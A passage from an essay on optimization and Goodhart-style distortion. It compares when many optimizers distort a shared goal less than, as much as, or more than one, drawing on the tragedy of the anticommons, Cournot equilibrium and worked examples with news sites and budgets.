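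Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that officials may not be trying to maximize income, and that they often need a reason to refuse. Requiring approval from several agencies also stops some projects that should be stopped. But the examples show that many optimizers can do harm by holding back too much. An organization that adds a review office after every failure, and judges each office only by the problems it prevents, could end up getting very little work done, even if it has very few problems.

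### How far do these games generalize?

Buchanan and Yoon note that overuse and underuse are exactly symmetric only if the relation between price and quantity is a straight line. Parisi and colleagues show that the direction of each effect does not depend on this condition. They consider two identical agents whose activity brings diminishing returns. Each agent stops when further activity no longer benefits it, and ignores the effect on the other. As a result, both do more than is best for them jointly if one agent's activity hurts the other, and less if it helps.

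*The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) rejects Buchanan and Yoon's model as incorrect even on its own economic assumptions. It also argues that single ownership is the wrong remedy when the resource is knowledge. The table offers some support for this second objection. A sole seller achieves only 75 percent of the possible value because it turns away everyone who would pay less than its price, even though serving them would cost nothing. That zero-cost assumption fits knowledge better than the parking lot, since one person's use of knowledge doesn't crowd out anyone else's. Free access to knowledge might therefore produce more value than a single owner would, though a single owner is still better than ten with separate vetoes.

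The figures for larger groups also assume that the optimizers reach equilibrium. Cournot argued that two sellers would, because each reaction is smaller than the last. With straight-line demand, each seller reduces its output by half of any increase in the others' total output. If all sellers react at once, their distance from equilibrium halves each round when there are two of them. With three sellers, the distance never shrinks, as with the three news sites that sent alerts. With four, it grows by half each round until someone's output hits zero.

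Dividing control is also easier than recombining it. Parisi and colleagues point out that a single owner can split a property without bargaining with anyone, but reuniting the parts requires an agreement among all the new owners. Some of them may hold out for a better price. A society unsure whether one optimizer or many would do less damage therefore has some reason to be careful about divisions it might later want to reverse.

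### When do many distort less, as much or more?

Many optimizers distort a goal less than one optimizer with the same total resources when their metrics cover different parts of the goal and each controls resources that the others can't take. They also distort it less when they compete to provide what people want and people can recognize it. The convex-hull theorem about competing AI providers has this condition too.

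Many weak optimizers cause as much distortion as one strong optimizer when they all push on the same proxy, the effects of their choices add up, and a single optimizer would have no reason to hold back. The 100 news sites and the company with the same 400 headlines meet these conditions. Limiting how strongly each site optimizes would help only if it also limited their combined optimization.

Many optimizers distort a goal more than one would when each bears only part of the damage it causes or receives only part of the benefit it creates. A single owner of the whole system has a reason for restraint that the separate optimizers lack. Optimizers that share a goal can also do more damage than one if they can't see how close their combined effort is to a dangerous threshold.

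A real division of control may meet several of these conditions at once, so their effects have to be weighed against each other. Suppose the optimizers of happiness and beauty in the budget example fight over the budget instead of keeping to their own halves. If they waste a third of it, as the two labs that bid for telescope time did, utility ends at 6.5 instead of 7.7. The second metric helps enough here that they would have to waste about 61 percent of the budget before they did as badly as the single optimizer of happiness. That benefit would disappear if both optimizers adopted the same metric and kept fighting.
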